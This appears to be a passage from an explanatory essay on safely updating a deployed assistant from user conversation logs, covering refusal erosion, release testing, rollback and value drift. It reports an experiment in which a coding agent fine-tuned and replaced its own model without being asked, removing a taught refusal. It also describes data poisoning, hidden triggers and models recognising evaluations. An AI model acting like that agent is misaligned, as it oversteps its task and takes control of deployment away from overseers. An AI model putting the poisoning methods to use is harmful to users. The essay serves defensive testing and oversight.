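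The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that sometimes refuses requests. Users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it gradually refuses less, although nobody has attacked it. It may also learn how to exploit software flaws from researchers who discuss them for good reasons. The results of earlier tests of its refusals or its dangerous knowledge would then be wrong.

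### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety even when the training data contained nothing harmful. Several groups have since found the same with standard instruction data, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which also lists the proposed explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or a small part of the weights, so a small change can undo it. Models may also tend to revert towards their pretraining behaviour, which was learned from far more data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that produces refusals, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and to restore.

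Training only an adapter doesn't prevent the problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of two models, though less than training on harmful examples did. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that examples with large gradients damaged a model's safety most, and that leaving them out preserved more of it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless data did comparatively little damage, but that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse could also make it answer harmful ones. A provider's logs contain many complaints about needless refusals, so a provider that trains on those complaints should test again whether the model refuses harmful requests.

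Other results are less alarming. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained adapters for four models on five harmless datasets and tested the models with 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. By the end of training on tasks with checkable answers, only the smallest model gave more harmful answers on average than before training. The two largest, with eight billion parameters each, were back near their starting level, and one model had become safer.

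They also found that the measurements could be misleading. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a safety question with a single letter, and an automatic judge marked many of these letters as unsafe. In another comparison, judging the same models on harmfulness and on refusals led to different conclusions. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues had already found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could change safety scores by a surprising amount (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025).

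A provider therefore can't predict from the literature whether its own update will weaken refusals. It has to test each candidate update, repeat the safety tests, and have people read a sample of the answers as well as the scores.

### What to test before release

The provider gives the same tests to the new model and the one in service.

| Test | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retained skills | Both models answer questions on many subjects and in many languages | Skills without questions, and losses on text unlike the core data |
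| New skills | Both models answer requests from lessons kept out of training | Mistakes that the judge accepted in training and test lessons alike |
| Refusals | Both receive dangerous requests, and harmless ones that sound dangerous | Long attempts at persuasion, and untested languages |
| Sycophancy | Both answer a question with and without a user's mistaken opinion | Flattery of only certain kinds of people |
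| Leakage | Software measures the exposure of planted marker strings | Secrets that leak in different words |
| Injected claims | Both answer plain questions about phone numbers, prices and links that first appeared in the logs | False claims that nobody listed |
| Changed answers | Both answer recent requests, and reviewers study the differences | Behaviour that those requests don't bring out |

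To test new skills, the provider should hold out all the lessons from certain users. If it held out lessons at random, an attacker's lessons would probably end up in both the training set and the test set, and a model that had learned the attacker's false claim would get a better score. People should also check the expected answers in the held-out lessons, since those lessons passed the same judge as the rest.

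Comparing changed answers is useful because reviewers don't have to guess beforehand what might have gone wrong. Suppose the old and new models answer the same 20,000 recent requests, and their answers differ in substance on 3,000. A language model can sort these by the kind of change, and reviewers can read a few from each group. They might notice that the new model recommends one brand of software unusually often, which no prepared test would have covered.

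A perfect score doesn't prove that a fault is absent. If the new model refuses all of 1,000 dangerous requests, its true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. If one in 1,000 of the provider's conversations contained a dangerous request, that would allow 30 failures a month. (These figures are invented.)

A hidden trigger is much harder to find. If an attacker builds one from three words in a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers, and a million tests would have a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. The provider has an advantage over an outside tester because a trigger planted through this month's logs must appear somewhere in this month's lessons. The provider can take phrases that are unusually common in the lessons, add them to ordinary test questions and see whether the answers change. It can also do trial training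 runs on suspicious batches. Both methods can miss a trigger that is an ordinary word or a particular subject, and neither can prove that there is no backdoor.

The Oxford initiative hopes that researchers will eventually be able to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact after an update. Damage to these mechanisms might be visible before the model's behaviour changes. But the initiative acknowledges that mature tools for tracking them through training don't yet exist.

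The tests can also become less useful over time. The Oxford initiative warns that a model might learn to recognise evaluations and behave more cautiously in them, or learn to pass them if they end up in its training data. The provider should exclude its testers' accounts from the logs, write some tests in the style of real chats, and reserve one set of questions for the final candidate. If it picks the best of 20 candidates using the same questions, some of that candidate's lead will be due to luck.

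### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the old model answers 90 per cent of a certain kind of question correctly and the new one 89 per cent. The provider wants a test that reports a difference in only 5 per cent of cases when there is none (the significance level), and detects a real fall of this size in 80 per cent of cases (the power). If each model answers its own random set of questions, each set needs

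n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The result is 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0979) / 0.0001, or about 14,700 questions per model. With only 1,000 questions per model, the provider would detect the fall about 11 per cent of the time.

It can do much better by giving both models the same questions. Some questions are harder than others, and with separate sets, one model may happen to get more of the hard ones. With paired questions, this source of error disappears. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, show no difference, and only those where one succeeds and the other fails count for or against the new model. The formula becomes approximately

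n = 7.84 × (share right to wrong + share wrong to right) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,400 |
| 5% | 4% | 7,100 |
| 9.9% | 8.9% | 14,700 |

Accuracy falls by one point in every row. The last row describes two models whose mistakes are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. Two successive versions of one model should be much more alike. When Cho and colleagues trained a model on medical exam questions, about 7.2 per cent of its answers on unrelated tasks changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At that rate, the provider would need about 5,600 questions.

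These numbers assume that the questions are independent, so 20 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 20 different questions. The provider also runs many tests at once. If it runs 40 at the 5 per cent level, about two will show a significant change even if the update has changed nothing, and about one of those will be a fall. The provider should therefore repeat any test with a worrying result on fresh questions.

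An update may have changed a model's performance even if the test result isn't significant. If the old and updated models score the same on 2,400 paired questions and 3 per cent of the answers changed, the updated model's true score could still be about 0.7 points higher or lower than the old one's.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the provider blocks any update that scores more than one percentage point below the previous version. If each update lowers the score by half a point, every update passes, and after 12 updates the score has fallen from 90 to 84 per cent.

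The provider therefore also needs a fixed baseline, such as the model it had before the first update on logs. If each update loses half a point, a limit of two points below that baseline would block the fifth update, when the total loss reaches 2.5 points. A large accumulated loss is also easier to detect than the small steps that caused it. Detecting a half-point fall takes about four times as many questions as detecting a one-point fall, whereas a fall from 90 to 84 takes only about 490 questions per model, even without pairing.

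Comparing with a fixed baseline makes sense only for abilities that should stay the same. Answers about tax rates should change when the rates do, so the provider has to update the correct answers to those questions. If it accepts a loss in one skill for a gain in another, it should record the decision and leave the baseline unchanged.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) show in *SafeAnchor* how much safety a model can lose over just three updates. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, on medicine, then law, then programming, using 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score combines refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

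| Training | Safety | New subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary adapters | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| Adapters, with 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| Full SafeAnchor method | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

With ordinary adapters, the safety score fell by more than half, while the general knowledge score fell by only 1.3 points. A provider that tested only knowledge and skills would have thought the updates were successful.

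The full method estimates which directions of change in the adapter's weights matter most for safe answers, and largely removes those directions from each training step. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to safety prompts. After each update, it measures how many of 200 dangerous requests the model refuses. If the refusal rate is more than 5 per cent below the original model's, in relative terms, it briefly trains the model on safety data. This extra training took place after 3 of 15 updates.

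Guo and colleagues trained on narrow subjects and used three passes through the data, so a single pass over a broad mixture of chats should do less damage. They found a similar decline in a second model of about the same size, but both models are much smaller than today's large assistants. The result is still a good reason to compare refusals with a fixed baseline. The Oxford initiative suggests a similar rule for regulators, under which developers would have to keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested and retest it if it drifted too far.

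### Keeping control of who can release a model

These tests don't help if a model can go into service without them. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security lab Irregular, describes how this can happen by accident. The researchers assigned a coding agent the routine task of fixing an application that gave wrong answers. The same open-weight model powered both the application and the agent. The agent traced the problem to the model, fine-tuned it and replaced the original with the new version, although nobody had asked it to train or release anything. The change affected every service that used the model, including future copies of the agent.

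According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the researchers planted six made-up secrets in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them. In another test, the agent's training removed a refusal that the researchers had taught the model.

These were controlled experiments in which the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and a way to release the model. Agents were less likely to propose fine-tuning when there was a clear fix in the application itself, and they sometimes failed to complete an update. The experiments therefore don't show how often this happens in practice. But a provider may well use agents to investigate complaints, prepare lessons and run training jobs, and each of these tasks could seem to justify a quick repair to the model.

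Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may modify a model and on how the modified model is evaluated and approved. The provider can store modified models where the live service can't load them, and require a signature from someone outside the training team before moving one into live storage. The signature should apply to one exact file, so that any later change to the weights invalidates it.

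### Staged release and monitoring

Even good tests cover only a small part of what users will ask, so the provider first releases the new version to a few randomly chosen accounts and leaves the rest on the old one. It compares the two groups over the same days because a news story or the end of the tax year can change what everyone asks. The provider might move from 1 per cent of users to 10 per cent and then to all of them, checking the results before each step.

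With 10 million conversations a month, a new version that handles 1 per cent of them for a week gets about 23,000 conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of appearing at least once in that week, but one that affects one in a million has only about a 2 per cent chance. A fault can also appear without anyone noticing. Of the 5,000 customers who ask for the bank's phone number each month, only about 12 would get the new version that week, and those who received the fraudster's number would have no immediate reason to complain.

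The provider should decide beforehand what to measure and which results will stop the release. Useful measures include repeated requests, corrections, refusals, answer lengths and reports of harm. Ratings alone can be misleading, as the release and rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o showed. The test also needs enough data to detect small changes. Detecting a rise in repeated requests from 5.0 to 5.5 per cent requires about 31,000 conversations with each version, which takes more than nine days if 1 per cent of users receive the update but only one day if 10 per cent do.

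A customer may not discover a wrong contract clause or a false phone number until months after the conversation, so the provider needs a way to trace a late report to the model version that gave the answer.

### Undoing an update

If a release goes wrong, the provider can roll it back by returning the previous version to service. To do this, it has to keep the old weights and the hidden instructions, safety filters and other software that worked with them. It should practise the switch before an emergency. A rollback also brings back the mistakes that the update had fixed.

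Returning to old weights removes the faulty version from service but doesn't fix the versions that came after it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fraudster's 120 lessons get into version 3, which then gives his number to 4,000 of the 5,000 customers who ask for the bank's. If 30 in 5,000 of their conversations become lessons, the same rate as for real customers before the attack, the next update will receive 24 more lessons with the false number. These lessons come from honest people with ordinary accounts, so a check on accounts won't find them.

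The table shows how the fault could spread before anyone finds it.

| Version | Starting weights | Lessons from conversations with | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Version 1 | Version 1 | None |
| 3 | Version 2 | Version 2 | Contains the planted lessons |
| 4 | Version 3 | Version 3 | Inherits the fault through weights and lessons |
| 5 | Original model | Version 4 | May inherit it through lessons |

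Version 5 shows that starting again from the original weights isn't enough if the training data came from an affected model. The fault can also return through replayed lessons, core data that an affected version generated, or a judge that learned from that version's answers. Because of subliminal learning, some of what a model inherits may not be visible in the text. The forum post *research agenda supervising ais improving ais* makes a related point about successive models in general, noting that GPT-4's training data probably contained text written by GPT-3.

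To find everything that an affected version has influenced, the provider needs two kinds of records. For each lesson, it records the original log, the model version that wrote the answer, the versions of the judge and auditor that approved it, and every update that used it. For each model version, it records the starting weights, the exact mixture, the training settings and the test results. The provider also needs these records to handle erasure requests.

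With these records, the provider can return to version 2 and find the lessons that came from conversations with versions 3 and 4, about 436,000 at 218,000 a month. It can save some of them by keeping the users' requests, having version 2 write new answers, and sending the results through the judge and auditor again. It must also find and delete the fraudster's original lessons, which came from conversations with version 2. Then it trains a new version from version 2's weights and tests it for the known fault, using many different wordings of the question.

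If the provider doesn't know when the fault began, it can test earlier versions to find the first one affected, but only if it has kept them.

### Could repeated learning change a model's goals?

The faults described so far concern particular answers or habits. The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways repeated learning could change what a model tends to pursue in general.

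First, the developer loses some control over what the model learns to value. Before release, a company can choose training tasks that don't reward bad behaviour. Learning from deployment adds a training stage in which the model learns to do well at whatever job people give it. The essay compares this with people who become less honest about their time when they are paid by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained are a small experimental example.

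Second, a model might reorganise its values by reasoning about them. If being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, the model might settle on a simpler principle that covers both, as a person might move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. The researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematization. The result could be better or worse by human standards. A model trained on its chats could keep such a conclusion after the chat ends.

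Third, values could spread from one copy of a model to others through shared memories or weights. The essay cites chatbot personas that have persuaded users to post text that helps other people recreate those personas. A monthly update could train a persona that appeared in a few thousand long chats into the model everyone uses.

Safety training would also lose what the essay calls its last-mover advantage. It normally comes near the end of a model's development, so later training has little chance to override it. Training on users' conversations would come after it and could override it. If the developer kept dangerous material out of pretraining, the model may still learn it from users.

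How serious this is depends largely on how far the updates can move the model and whether anyone can inspect them. The most worrying updates, according to the essay, are those that have no limit and that people can't read. The essay describes a public release of such systems as somewhat unlikely and predicts that companies will release tested snapshots instead. In a monthly offline cycle, the provider releases tested snapshots and can discard a candidate whose behaviour has changed too much.

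The second reply is to repeat safety training in every cycle, including examples of the character the developer wants the model to have. A provider could mix this data into the lessons, but in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, 10 per cent safety data prevented less than half of the loss. The provider could also add a short round of safety training after the lessons, so that safety again comes last. It would then repeat all the release tests, because this round can cause forgetting too.

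Regular updates could even help, since a developer that discovers bad behaviour in the deployed model can train against it within weeks. The essay describes this as a possible benefit, but says that a method that teaches skills well may not do the same for values.

The argument that training could change a model's goals rests mostly on analogies and on experiments with much simpler systems. It's also difficult to test, because a model's goals can only be inferred from its behaviour, and a model that recognised a test might behave differently in it. The provider can at least write several hundred long scenarios in which honesty, helpfulness and a user's approval conflict, and compare each version's choices with the original model's. Comparing only with the previous month's version could miss a gradual change in values that would be clear after a year.
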